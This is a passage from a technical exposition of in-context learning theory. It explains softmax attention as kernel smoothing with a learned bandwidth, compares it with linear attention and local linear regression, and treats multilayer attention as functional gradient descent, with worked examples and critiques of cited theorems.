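This is the average label plus one step of gradient descent for linear regression on the labels' deviations from that average. The layer reproduces constants exactly but remains linear in the query apart from the offset. On the three-point example it predicts 0.667, and 10.667 after the shift. It has one guarantee of the denominator and none of the higher powers of the exponential. It reached 80.2% in Swin-T, against 81.3% for softmax attention, but this is weak evidence about how much those powers matter, because the network's other layers are nonlinear and can supply the nonlinearity that the attention layer lacks.

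Fan and colleagues use a similar formula, with $w_i/\sum_j w_j$ in place of $1/n$. A longer query vector again sharpens the weights, though more slowly than in softmax attention. Some weights could in theory become negative, but none did in their image experiments.

Han and colleagues' second explanation is that softmax attention focuses more on nearby tokens. DeiT-T divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and adds one extra token, so if attention were random, the 3 by 3 block around a patch would receive about 4.6% of that patch's attention. Softmax attention gives the block far more than that, especially in early layers, and more than either linear version does. They also hid tokens from trained models without retraining them. With 49 randomly chosen tokens hidden, accuracy was 71.1% for softmax attention and 69.5% for subtractive linear attention. With the 7 by 7 block around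 each query hidden instead, accuracy fell to 9.0% and 20.0%, so softmax attention relied more on nearby tokens.

Adding a small term that gives extra weight to the surrounding 3 by 3 block raised the subtractive layer's accuracy in Swin-T from 80.2% to 82.4% at the largest attention window, compared with 81.3% for softmax. The term depends on a patch's position in the image and involves no exponential. "Local" in these experiments therefore means close in the image, whereas in regression it means that the context input $x_i$ is close to the query $x$.

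## Softmax attention as a local average with a learned width

Softmax attention closely resembles a method that Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published in 1964 for estimating a function from scattered examples. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts the label at a point $x$ by averaging the labels of the examples, with more weight on the nearby ones:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i K_h(x_i-x)\,y_i}{\sum_j K_h(x_j-x)} .$$

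Here $K_h$ is a smoothing kernel, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how far its weight extends. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K_h(u)=\exp(-\|u\|^2/2h^2)$.

If every input has length one, this estimator with a Gaussian kernel is exactly softmax attention. Expanding the squared distance gives $\tfrac12\|x_i-x\|^2=1-x_i\cdot x$, and therefore

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x_i-x\|^2}{2h^2}\Big)=e^{-1/h^2}\,e^{\,x_i\cdot x/h^2}.$$

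All context examples share the factor $e^{-1/h^2}$, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. The result is softmax attention with scores $\beta\,x_i\cdot x$, where $\beta=1/h^2$. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* and note that the bandwidth $h$ is the square root of the softmax temperature.

Transformers usually divide each inner product by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key vector. On the unit sphere, this corresponds to a bandwidth of $d^{1/4}$, or 2.83 when $d=64$. Points on the sphere are at most 2 apart, so a window this wide covers the whole sphere. An example identical to the query would get only 1.28 times the weight of one on the opposite side. Trained models can narrow the window by using query and key vectors with lengths greater than 1.

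When lengths differ from one example to the next, the identity gains an extra factor:

$$e^{\beta x_i\cdot x}=e^{\beta\|x\|^2/2}\;e^{\beta\|x_i\|^2/2}\;e^{-\beta\|x_i-x\|^2/2}.$$

The first factor depends only on the query and cancels. The middle factor gives longer keys more weight regardless of the query, and the last is the Gaussian kernel. For example, with $\beta=1$ and the query $(1,0)$, the context input $(1,0)$ matches the query exactly. The Gaussian kernel would give a second input, $(2,0)$, only 0.61 times as much weight as the first, but softmax attention gives it 2.72 times as much. The description of softmax attention as an average over nearby examples therefore applies to inputs of equal length, or to models that rescale their keys.

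### The trade between bias and variance

Suppose each label is $f(x_i)$ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the attention weights are $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and sum to one, the expected squared error at the query is

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i f(x_i)-f(x)\Big)^2+\sigma^2\sum_i a_i^2 .$$

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from including examples where $f$ has a different value. The second is the variance. The sum $\sum_i a_i^2$ equals $1/n$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight. A narrow window usually lowers the bias and raises the variance.

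On the three-point example, tripling the scores reduces the bandwidth from 1 to 0.58 and moves the prediction from 0.755 to 0.953, close to the correct answer of 1. It also puts 95% of the weight on one example, so noise in the labels is barely averaged out. The last three columns of the table give the expected squared error if the labels had noise with the standard deviation shown.

| $\beta$ | Prediction without noise | $\sum_i a_i^2$ | Error, noise 0.3 | Error, noise 0.5 | Error, noise 1 |
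|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.141 | 0.194 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.511 | 0.106 | 0.188 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.084 | 0.229 | 0.908 |

Each of the three widths is best at one noise level, so no single width suits all tasks. A softmax layer trained on many tasks can therefore benefit from learning about width, but linear attention has no width to adjust.

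### Training as the choice of a bandwidth

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, worked out which width is optimal. Earlier theory had taken the width as given. They summarise a result from a 2023 paper by Chi Han, Ziqi Wang and colleagues that explains in-context learning in language models as kernel regression. The paper proves that the output of a kernel smoother similar to softmax attention, with the score matrix fixed at the inverse covariance of the inputs, converges to the Bayes posterior as the number of context examples grows. The theorem does not cover how training would change that matrix.

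Collins and colleagues studied one softmax attention head with noisy labels. They fixed the value matrix so that the head outputs an average of the labels, and minimised the expected squared error over the score matrix $M$. Their two families of tasks, for inputs on the unit sphere, are

$$f(x)=l\,(w\cdot x)+b \qquad\text{(affine)},$$

$$f(x)=l_1\,(w\cdot x)_+ + l_2\,(-w\cdot x)_+ + b \qquad\text{(ReLU)},$$

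where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The direction $w$ is uniform on the sphere, and $l$, $l_1$, $l_2$ and $b$ are uniform between $-L$ and $L$. A ReLU task has one slope on one side of a plane and an unrelated slope on the other. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest rate at which it changes between any two points, and in both families it is at most $L$.

They first showed that the best $M$ is a multiple of the identity, $\beta I$. The proof requires each function to be Lipschitz, the family to stay the same when the inputs are rotated, and the average of $f(x)f(x')$ over tasks to increase with $x\cdot x'$. A general $M$ centres the weights on the direction of $Mx$ instead of $x$. Expanding the squared error gives three terms. The squared true label doesn't involve the layer, and the squared prediction has the same average for any centre by rotational symmetry.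 The direction therefore affects only the product of prediction and true label, which is largest when the weights peak at the query itself, because the labels there most resemble the query's.

Choosing a $d\times d$ matrix thus reduces to choosing one number, the bandwidth $1/\sqrt\beta$. If the inputs lie on an ellipsoid with shape matrix $\Sigma$ instead of a sphere, and the tasks are stretched to match, the best matrix is $\beta\Sigma^{-1}$. Linear attention learns a similar correction, and both corrections stay fixed after training.

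The optimal bandwidth comes from balancing the two errors. Across a window of radius $1/\sqrt\beta$, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ changes by at most about $L/\sqrt\beta$, so the squared bias is at most of order $L^2/\beta$. About $n\beta^{-d/2}$ examples fall inside the window, so the variance is of order $\sigma^2\beta^{d/2}/n$. The two are equal when

$$\beta\approx\Lambda^{2/(d+2)},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

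Steeper functions and more examples therefore call for a narrower window, and more noise for a wider one.

The full theorem (their Theorem 3.4) replaces this estimate with bounds on any minimiser of the training loss. It assumes that $n$ exceeds some constant and that $\sigma^2$ lies between order $n^{-d/2}$ and order $nL^2$. Up to factors that depend only on $d$, the bounds are:

| Tasks | $\beta$ is at least | $\beta$ is at most |
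|---|---|---|
| Affine | $\Lambda^{1/(d+4)}$ | $\Lambda^{2(d+2)/((d+1)(d+4))}$ |
| ReLU | $\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}$ | $\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$ |

The bounds leave a range because the bias is hard to bound from below. For an affine function, labels that are too high on one side of the query mostly cancel labels that are too low on the other. The remaining bias comes from the curvature of the sphere. The average of points around $x$ lies inside the sphere, at a depth of order $1/\beta$, so the squared bias is of order $L^2/\beta^2$. The proof sketch by Collins and colleagues uses $L^2/\beta^2$ at one step and $L^2/\beta$ at another.

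The exact exponents are somewhat uncertain. For affine tasks, the denominator of the upper exponent is $d+1$ in the theorem but $d$ in the appendix proof. For large $n$, balancing the bias of order $L^2/\beta^2$ against the variance gives $\Lambda^{2/(d+4)}$, which lies inside both ranges. The count of examples in the window also looks off by one dimension, because the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions is $(d-1)$-dimensional. On a circle, for example, the share of examples within a small distance $r$ of the query is proportional to $r$, not $r^2$. These discrepancies don't change whether increasing $L$, $\sigma$ or $n$ raises or lowers the bandwidth.

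The best $\beta$ depends on $n$, but a trained layer has one $\beta$, tuned to the prompt lengths used in training. On a prompt ten times longer, in five dimensions, the best $\beta$ is 1.9 times larger by the estimate $\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$, and the layer cannot change its $\beta$ to match. Santos and colleagues note that several recent models adjust the effective bandwidth to the sequence length.

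Collins and colleagues checked the theorem by training the layer on ReLU tasks and on cosine tasks, $f(x)=\cos(L\,w\cdot x)$, in five dimensions. Their default setting was $L=1$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $n=20$, and they varied one quantity at a time over ten runs. The norm of $M$ grew with $L$, from 0 to 3.2, for both families and for both uniform and non-uniform inputs. It grew more slowly with more noise ($\sigma$ up to 10) and faster with more examples ($n$ from 5 to 500). Their plots, which cover the first 2,000 training steps, support the direction of each effect but do not test the exponents.

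### Transfer to new kinds of task

A layer whose only adjustable quantity is a width can learn only how steep and how noisy its tasks are, not whether they are straight, bent or wavy. Collins and colleagues show in their Theorem 3.5 that, as a result, a layer trained on ReLU tasks with Lipschitz constant $L$ has an error of at most order $L^2/\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}$ on any task with the same constant, whatever its shape.

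To test this, they trained three layers on affine, ReLU and cosine tasks, all with $L=1$, $d=5$, $n=200$ and $\sigma=0.01$, and evaluated each layer on all three families. The errors were similar for every pairing. They then tested on cosine tasks with $L=1$ and changed the steepness of the training tasks. A layer trained on affine tasks with $L=1$ did well, while layers trained on cosine tasks with $L=0.1$ or $L=10$ did much worse, even though those tasks had the right shape. (An early version of the paper has a caption that lists the first training set as cosine. In the published version by Collins and colleagues, the text, caption and legend all give affine tasks.)

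The mismatch in this test is large. On the unit sphere, $\cos(0.1\,w\cdot x)$ never drops below 0.995, so the labels vary by less than the noise. Training on such tasks teaches the layer to average everything. The experiment does not show how much error a mismatch of a factor of two would cause.

Collins and colleagues conclude that a matching Lipschitz constant is both sufficient and necessary for learning a new task in context, but the evidence that it is necessary is weaker. For ReLU test tasks with a different constant $L'$, the theorem gives lower bounds on the error of order $L'^2/\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$ when $L'>L$, and of order $\Lambda^{d/(2d+4)}/n$ when $L'<L$. Both bounds go to zero as the prompt gets longer, so a mismatched layer can still improve with more examples, but its width is wrong for the task. According to the appendix, the mismatched layer's error on much steeper tasks scales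 as $L'^2$, instead of the smaller $L'^{2d/(d+2)}$ for a well-matched width.

### How much of the gap to linear attention is a missing constant

Theorem 3.6 in the same paper compares this with linear attention. For tasks from the ReLU family with inputs uniform on the sphere, the error of linear attention is at least of order $L^2$ for every choice of $M$ and every prompt length, while the error of softmax attention shrinks as $\Lambda$ grows. Collins and colleagues present this as evidence that softmax is necessary.

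Their proof rests on the mean of $f$ over the inputs. Linear attention is linear in the query, so its prediction averages to zero over the sphere, and it cannot reproduce the offset $b$. But a model builder could easily repair that by adding a constant coordinate to every input. To see what the repair would achieve, write $u=w\cdot x$ and split a ReLU task into parts:

$$f(x)=b+\frac{l_1+l_2}{2}\,|u|+\frac{l_1-l_2}{2}\,u .$$

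Linear attention can fit the last term, but without a constant coordinate it cannot fit the first two, because they are even. On average over tasks, $b^2$ is $L^2/3$, the squared coefficient of $|u|$ is $L^2/6$, and $u^2$ is $1/d$. The unavoidable error is therefore $L^2/3+L^2/(6d)$, or $0.367L^2$ in five dimensions.

A constant coordinate lets the layer use the average label. With many examples, that average supplies both $b$ and the mean of the $|u|$ term. The remaining error comes from the variation of $|u|$ around its mean. In five dimensions, $|u|$ has mean 0.375 and variance 0.059, which leaves an error of $0.0099L^2$.

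| Linear attention with unlimited examples, $d=5$ | Affine tasks | ReLU tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as given | $0.333L^2$ | $0.367L^2$ |
| Inputs with a constant coordinate | 0 | $0.0099L^2$ |

A constant coordinate would thus close about 97% of the gap on the ReLU tasks and all of it on the affine tasks, to which the proof also applies. The theorem still holds in form, since $0.0099L^2$ is of order $L^2$, but with a constant 37 times smaller.

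The remaining 3% is a real limit. Even with a constant coordinate, the prediction is a constant plus a term linear in the query, and the best such fit to the symmetric V shape of $|u|$ is a horizontal line. When $l_1=l_2$, the task is a pure V, and with many examples the layer can predict only its average height. Softmax attention can fit the V because it uses the labels near the query.

Even this advantage is uncertain at practical prompt lengths. In the setting of the transfer experiments, $L^2/\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}$ is $0.13L^2$, and the upper bound on the error is this value times an unknown constant. The actual error may be far lower, but the theorem alone does not show that softmax attention would beat linear attention with a constant coordinate at $n=200$.

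### Discarding irrelevant directions

A kernel smoother that measures distance in all directions wastes examples when the label depends on only a few of them, because two inputs can agree in those few and still be far apart. Since $M$ is a matrix, it can change the window's shape as well as its width, and Collins and colleagues proved in a special case that training makes use of this (Theorem 4.4).

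In that case the tasks are linear and share a $k$-dimensional subspace, $f(x)=a\cdot B^\top x$, where the columns of $B$ are orthonormal and $a$ is uniform on the unit sphere in $k$ dimensions. Each input is the sum of a relevant part of fixed length $c_u$ inside the subspace and an irrelevant part outside it. The two parts have independent, uniformly random directions, and the irrelevant part may be arbitrarily long. The theorem covers symmetric matrices $M$ whose norm on the subspace is at most $1/c_u^2$, and requires either noiseless labels or a prompt with exactly two examples. The best matrix is then $cBB^\top$ for some positive $c$, so the scores do not depend on the irrelevant part.

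If $M$ responded to the irrelevant part, each exponential weight would be multiplied by a random factor unrelated to the example's label. In their proof, Collins and colleagues showed that reducing the largest of these factors always lowers the expected error, until all the factors are equal. The cap on the norm keeps the scores between −1 and 1, so the theorem applies only to wide windows, where the largest weight is at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the smallest. The theorem establishes which directions matter but doesn't determine how narrow the window should be.

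They tested less restricted cases with $d=10$, $k=2$, $n=50$ and $\sigma=0.01$, on three families: an affine function with a fixed offset of 2, the square of a projection, and the cosine of four times a projection. In all three, softmax attention's test error fell as it recovered the subspace, while linear attention learned no meaningful structure.

This comparison is less informative than it looks. The square and the cosine are even functions, so the best linear attention layer's output does not depend on its prompt, and training does not push the layer to learn any direction. The affine tasks have a linear part, but their offset of 2 is another constant that the linear layer cannot fit. The positive result for softmax attention on nonlinear tasks does not depend on this comparison, and it covers cases that the theorem does not.

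### Fitting a line instead of a constant

On a sloping function, a weighted average is biased unless the examples balance around the query. The right bandwidth reduces this bias but does not remove it. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, each label equals its input, and the kernel is Gaussian with $h=1$. At the query 1.5, the estimator correctly gives 1.5. At the query 3, it gives 2.48 because all the other examples lie below the query. A narrower window would reduce the bias but increase the variance.

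The number of examples the smoother needs grows quickly with dimension. For affine tasks with the optimal width, the error falls as $\Lambda^{-4/(d+4)}$, so halving it takes about 11 times as many examples in ten dimensions and 64 times as many in twenty. Least squares needs only about twice as many, once there are clearly more examples than dimensions. The smoother needs more because it allows for curvature, which these tasks don't have. This fits the finding of von Oswald and colleagues that a single softmax head did worse than one gradient step on linear regression.

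Statisticians' usual remedy is local linear regression, and its derivation also clarifies what softmax attention computes. The softmax average is the constant $c$ that minimises $\sum_i a_i(y_i-c)^2$. Softmax attention therefore solves a regression problem exactly, but its model is a constant. Santos and colleagues refer to work in this vein as test-time regression: a layer fits a small regression to the keys and values in its prompt, anew for each query. Local linear regression adds a slope to the model,

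$$\min_{c,\,s}\ \sum_i a_i\big(y_i-c-s\cdot(x_i-x)\big)^2,$$

and predicts $c$, the height of the fitted line at the query. If $\bar x_a=\sum_i a_i x_i$ is the weighted centre of the inputs and $\bar y_a=\sum_i a_i y_i$ is the softmax prediction, the solution is

$$\hat y=\bar y_a+\hat s\cdot(x-\bar x_a),\qquad \hat s=\Big[\sum_i a_i(x_i-\bar x_a)(x_i-\bar x_a)^\top\Big]^{-1}\sum_i a_i(x_i-\bar x_a)(y_i-\bar y_a).$$

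The second term corrects for the distance between the query and the centre of the examples that the layer averaged. In the example above, the query is 3, the centre is 2.48 and the fitted slope is 1, so the correction is 0.52 and the prediction is exactly 3.

Both methods are special cases of this estimator. If the slope is fixed at zero, the correction vanishes and softmax attention remains. If the window is infinitely wide, all weights are equal and the fit is ordinary least squares with an intercept. If the context inputs also average to zero and a fixed multiple of the identity replaces the inverse matrix, the formula becomes the average label plus one gradient step. This is the subtractive linear attention that Han, Pu and colleagues tested in image models.

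Fitting the slope requires a separate $d\times d$ matrix inverse for each query, because each query weights the examples differently. If the window effectively contains fewer than $d+1$ examples, many slopes fit equally well, and a penalty on $s$ is needed to select one. As the penalty grows, the fitted slope shrinks toward zero and the prediction approaches that of softmax attention.

Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, tried this combination on tabular data. For each test row, they computed softmax weights over the training rows and fitted a weighted lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. They then blended its prediction with that of a single lasso fitted to all the data, choosing the proportion by cross-validation. They scored each pair of rows by the share of trees in a random forest that put both rows in the same leaf.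 They report that this worked far better than an inner product with learned weights for each feature.

The comparison used 12 public datasets, each randomly split into equal halves 50 times. For four of the datasets, the table gives the reduction in squared prediction error relative to the single lasso. The nearest-neighbour method predicts the unweighted average label of the closest rows, so it is a local constant fit.

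| Dataset | Attention-weighted lasso | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 75.0% | 48.2% |
| Concrete strength | 62.8% | 17.6% |
| Stock portfolio performance | 60.4% | −200.7% |
| Liver disorders | 0.2% | 3.6% |

The attention-weighted lasso beat the single lasso on 11 of the 12 datasets and was 0.4% worse on the other. It also beat nearest neighbours on 11, while nearest neighbours did worse than one global line on six. These results favour a local slope over a local constant, but they do not isolate the effect of the slope, because the nearest-neighbour method used a different measure of similarity and had no global model to fall back on. The size of the gains is also puzzling, because the window is very wide unless the temperature is lowered. The scores are shares of trees, which lie between 0 and 1, so without a lower temperature no row can get more than 2.72 times the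 weight of another. None of these models was a transformer, so the experiment shows what a local slope can add to attention weights, but not what trained attention layers do.

### Windows with an edge

The Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so softmax attention gives every example some weight. In a long prompt, many small weights on irrelevant tokens can add up and dilute the weight on relevant ones. Smoothing kernels with compact support avoid this because they are zero beyond a certain distance. The best known is the Epanechnikov kernel, proportional to $(1-\|u\|^2/h^2)_+$. Santos and colleagues showed that several sparse alternatives to softmax are kernel smoothers of this type when queries and keys have unit length.

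| Attention weights | Smoothing kernel | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Gaussian | Fixed by the temperature |
| Softmax over the $k$ highest scores | Gaussian, cut off after the $k$ nearest keys | Reaches the $k$-th nearest key |
| Score plus a constant, through ReLU, divided by the sum | Epanechnikov | Fixed |
| Sparsemax | Epanechnikov | Set by the scores |
| 1.5-entmax | Biweight, the square of Epanechnikov | Set by the scores |

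The fixed Epanechnikov window gives an undefined prediction, 0/0, when no key falls inside it. Sparsemax avoids this by choosing the width separately for each query. Its weights are $(s_i/\gamma-\tau)_+$, where $\gamma$ is a temperature and the threshold $\tau$ is set so that the weights sum to one. Santos and colleagues proved that this is the Epanechnikov smoother with bandwidth $h=\sqrt{2-2\gamma\tau}$. When many keys lie close to the query, $\tau$ is high and the window is narrow, and when few do, the window widens until it contains enough keys for the weights to sum to one. Entmax extends this to higher powers of the Epanechnikov kernel, and softmax is the limit as the power goes to infinity.

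On the three-point example with $\gamma=1$, the threshold is 0 and the bandwidth is $\sqrt2$, exactly the distance from the query to $(0,1)$, so that example gets no weight. The prediction is 1, which is correct. With $\gamma=2$ the bandwidth grows to $\sqrt3$, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the prediction is 0.75. So the temperature still controls the trade-off between bias and variance, and a sparsemax layer still has to learn it. Unlike in softmax, the width also depends on how crowded the examples are around each query. It does not depend on their labels, so it cannot adapt to an unusually steep function within a prompt.

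Santos and colleagues tested these kernels in Memory Mosaics, a transformer variant that uses the same vector as query and key and rescales it to a fixed length. They report that sparse kernels were competitive with softmax on language modelling, in-context learning and sequences longer than those in training. Each attention unit in Memory Mosaics is designed to be exactly a kernel smoother. The correspondence is only approximate in ordinary transformers, because they have separate query and key matrices and their vectors vary in length.

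## Attention as gradient descent on functions

Kernel smoothing describes a single softmax layer, but transformers stack many layers. The gradient-descent account of linear attention covers the whole stack, because each layer can take one more step. Cheng and colleagues extended that account to nonlinear attention by using functional gradient descent. Each step then adjusts a whole function $f$, which doesn't have to be linear, instead of a list of numbers such as the weight vector $w$.

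### A space of functions with lengths and angles

Gradient descent moves in the steepest direction, which is defined only once we choose how to measure the size of a change. The measure is Euclidean length for weight vectors, and a reproducing kernel $K$ can provide one for functions.

Fix a point $z$ and let the other argument of the kernel vary. The result is a function, and the usual notation for it is $K(\cdot,z)$. Weighted sums of such functions, $f=\sum_i \alpha_i K(\cdot,z_i)$, form a vector space, and the rule

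$$\langle K(\cdot,x),\,K(\cdot,z)\rangle = K(x,z)$$

defines an inner product on it. The squared length of $f$ is then $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K(z_i,z_j)$, which is never negative because the kernel is positive semidefinite. Adding the limits of all convergent sequences completes the space. Mathematicians call it the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of $K$, a Hilbert space being a vector space with an inner product and no missing limits.

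"Reproducing" refers to one property of this space, which follows directly from the rule above:

$$\langle f,\,K(\cdot,x)\rangle = f(x).$$

Evaluating a function at a point is thus the same as taking its inner product with one particular element of the space.

A kernel determines which functions the space contains and which of them count as simple, in the sense of having small length. With $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'$, the space contains exactly the linear functions $w\cdot x$, and the length of a function is the length of $w$. With $K(x,x')=\exp(x\cdot x')$, it contains polynomials of every degree, but high powers have large lengths. The $k$-th power of the first coordinate has squared length $k!$, which is 2 for the square, the target in the three-point example, and 24 for the fourth power.

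### The functional gradient

The error of a function on the context examples is

$$L(f)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

Suppose $f$ changes by a small amount $t$ in the direction of another function $g$. The rate of change of the error at $t=0$ is $\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,g(x_i)$. By the reproducing property, $g(x_i)=\langle g,K(\cdot,x_i)\rangle$, so this rate equals

$$\Big\langle g,\ \sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)K(\cdot,x_i)\Big\rangle .$$

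The gradient is whatever stands opposite $g$ in this inner product. A step of size $\eta$ against it gives

$$f_{\ell+1}=f_\ell+\eta\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_\ell(x_i)\big)\,K(\cdot,x_i).$$

Each example adds a copy of the kernel centred on its input and scaled by its residual $y_i-f_\ell(x_i)$. The kernel spreads each correction to other inputs, including the query. With $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'$ and $f_\ell(x)=w_\ell\cdot x$, the formula reduces to $w_{\ell+1}=w_\ell+\eta\sum_i(y_i-w_\ell\cdot x_i)\,x_i$, which is ordinary gradient descent for linear regression.

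Cheng and colleagues instead define the gradient as the steepest direction of length one. The factor that converts their step size into $\eta$ then depends on the labels in the prompt, and a layer with fixed weights cannot adjust for it. With the ordinary gradient used here, $\eta$ can stay the same for every prompt.

### One layer, one step

Proposition 1 in their paper gives the weights with which an attention layer performs this step, for any reproducing kernel and any set of context examples. The query and key matrices are the identity. The value matrix is zero except for its last entry, $-\eta_\ell$, so the layer reads and writes only the label row of the prompt. The layer uses $K(x_i,x_j)$ in place of the score, with no denominator.

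Let $u_j$ be the number in the label slot of token $j$. The layer updates every slot by the same rule:

$$u_j \ \leftarrow\ u_j-\eta_\ell\sum_{i=1}^n K(x_i,x_j)\,u_i .$$

The label row carries the residuals from layer to layer, as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues for linear attention. After $\ell$ layers, the slot of context example $i$ holds $y_i-f_\ell(x_i)$ and the query's slot holds $-f_\ell(x)$, so no token has to store the function itself. If the slots hold these values at layer $\ell$, the functional gradient step raises $f$ at $x_j$ by exactly $\eta_\ell$ times the sum, and subtracting that amount from token $j$'s slot gives the corresponding value for layer $\ell+1$.

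The table follows the three-point example with $K(x,x')=\exp(x\cdot x')$ and $\eta=0.2$. The query is $(1,0)$ and the correct answer is 1.

| Layers | Slot of $(1,0)$ | Slot of $(0,1)$ | Slot of $(-1,0)$ | Query's slot | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.383 | −0.400 | 0.383 | −0.617 | 0.617 |
| 2 | 0.227 | −0.336 | 0.227 | −0.773 | 0.773 |
| 3 | 0.154 | −0.244 | 0.154 | −0.846 | 0.846 |
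| 10 | 0.013 | −0.021 | 0.013 | −0.987 | 0.987 |

The first prediction is $0.2\,(e\cdot 1+1\cdot 0+e^{-1}\cdot 1)=0.617$. This step also raises the function to 0.4 at $(0,1)$, where the label is 0, so the residual there is −0.4. The second step adds $0.2\,(0.383\,e-0.400+0.383\,e^{-1})=0.156$. Linear attention predicts 0 on this prompt at any depth.

One line in the printed proof of Proposition 1 has $y_i-f_\ell(x)$ where it should have $y_i-f_\ell(x_i)$, as in the paper's equation 3.3. With the misprinted residual, the second prediction would be 0.730 instead of 0.773, and further steps would converge to 0.755, the prediction of a single softmax layer. This is because the prediction stops changing when $\sum_i (y_i-f(x))K(x_i,x)=0$, which happens when $f(x)$ is the kernel-weighted average of the labels, known as the kernel smoother. Functional gradient descent instead compares each label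 with the function's value at that label's own input.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends this idea to classification, proving that one attention layer with any reproducing kernel can perform one functional gradient step. The model has one function per class, and a softmax over their values gives the class probabilities. If all $C$ functions start at zero, every class has probability $1/C$, and under the usual logarithmic loss the residual is $1-1/C$ for the correct class and $-1/C$ for each other class. A second step would need more than attention, because the residuals would then depend on the functions through the softmax, and simple subtraction would no longer update the residuals correctly.

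### When the prediction is the best possible

Fitting the context labels can still give a poor prediction at the query, depending on where the labels come from. Proposition 2 assumes that they come from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. The process has mean zero, and the covariance between its values at $x$ and $x'$ is $K(x,x')$. With the exponential kernel and inputs of length one, for example, each label has variance 2.72, and the labels at two opposite points have a correlation of 0.14.

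Let $\mathbf K$ be the matrix of kernel values among the context inputs, $\mathbf k$ the vector of kernel values between the context inputs and the query, and $\mathbf y$ the vector of labels. The standard formula for conditional Gaussians gives the Bayes-optimal predictor as $\mathbf k^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y$. In the construction of Proposition 1, each layer multiplies the vector of residuals by $I-\eta\mathbf K$, so the prediction after $\ell$ layers is

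$$f_\ell(x)=\eta\,\mathbf k^\top\sum_{m=0}^{\ell-1}(I-\eta\mathbf K)^m\,\mathbf y .$$

This is a geometric series. If $\mathbf K$ is invertible and $\eta$ is small enough, the sum approaches $\mathbf K^{-1}/\eta$, and the prediction approaches the Bayes-optimal one. The stack of layers inverts $\mathbf K$ gradually, though no individual layer inverts a matrix. A single layer of linear attention could not perform the corresponding inversion for ridge regression.

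The step size $\eta$ is small enough if it is below $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbf K$. The printed proof requires $\eta$ to be smaller than the norm of $\mathbf K$, which must be a mistake, since the bound should shrink as the norm grows. In the three-point example $\lambda=4.33$, so the printed condition would allow a step size of 1. One component of the residuals would then grow by a factor of 3.33 at every layer.

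The correct condition also makes the construction depend on the prompt's length. Repeating the three examples three times raises $\lambda$ to 12.98, above the limit of 10 for $\eta=0.2$, so a network that converged on three examples diverges on nine. Softmax attention avoids this problem because duplicating the context leaves its output unchanged. The labels in Proposition 2 are also noise-free. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the Bayes-optimal predictor has $\mathbf K+\sigma^2I$ in place of $\mathbf K$, and the same construction with unlimited layers would fit the noise.

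A Bayes-optimal prediction is best on average over functions from the process, but it can be poor for a particular function. In the three-point example, the intended target is the square of the first coordinate, which is 0 at the query $(0,-1)$, but the prediction there converges to 0.736. Functional gradient descent starting from zero converges to the shortest function that fits the labels. Here that function has squared length 0.85, while the target, which also fits the three labels, has squared length 2.

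### Several kernels in one layer

A transformer layer usually has several attention heads and adds up their outputs. Reproducing kernels also add, because the sum of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. Proposition 3 combines these facts. Head $s$ has its own kernel $K_s$ and uses the same matrix $G_s$ for queries and keys. The layer then performs one functional gradient step for the kernel

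$$K_\diamond(x,x')=\sum_s K_s(G_s x,\,G_s x').$$

If the labels come from a Gaussian process with this kernel, the prediction again approaches the Bayes-optimal one as the number of layers grows. The matrices let each head use different coordinates, so one head could fit a linear trend in some of them and another could fit a curved function of the rest. The product of two reproducing kernels is also a reproducing kernel, but adding heads does not produce such products.

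Cheng and colleagues trained a transformer with one linear and one exponential head on prompts with 14 examples. It did as well as linear attention on labels from the linear kernel, and as well as exponential attention on labels from the exponential kernel. It beat both single-head models on labels from a mixed kernel, which was half linear in the first two coordinates and half exponential in the other three. They describe this as near-optimal prediction without prior knowledge of the data distribution. But they retrained the network for each of the three distributions, so the result does not show that one set of weights can identify the kernel from the prompt.

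### What the theorems say about training

Propositions 1 to 3 show that suitable weights exist. Theorems 1 and 2 concern the training loss, and unlike the propositions they also cover softmax and ReLU attention. Both make three main assumptions:

- After a linear rescaling of the inputs by a matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, rotating all of them leaves their distribution and the covariance of the labels unchanged.
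- The attention weights depend on the queries and keys only through their inner products.
- The value matrix doesn't mix inputs with labels.

The labels don't have to be Gaussian. For given inputs, the loss is quadratic in the labels, so only their covariance matters. The result also covers labels from random two-layer ReLU networks.

Theorem 1 further requires the layers to leave the inputs unchanged, as in Proposition 1. The loss then has stationary points, where its gradient is zero, at which the score in every layer is a multiple of $x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. If the nonlinearity is a reproducing kernel, the layers at these points perform functional gradient descent on rescaled inputs. Theorem 2 also allows the layers to change the inputs. In this setting, the loss has stationary points where each layer adds to every input a multiple of a weighted sum of the context inputs. In the linear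 case, these changes make the regression problem better conditioned, so later steps converge faster. Cheng and colleagues leave the interpretation open for other kernels.

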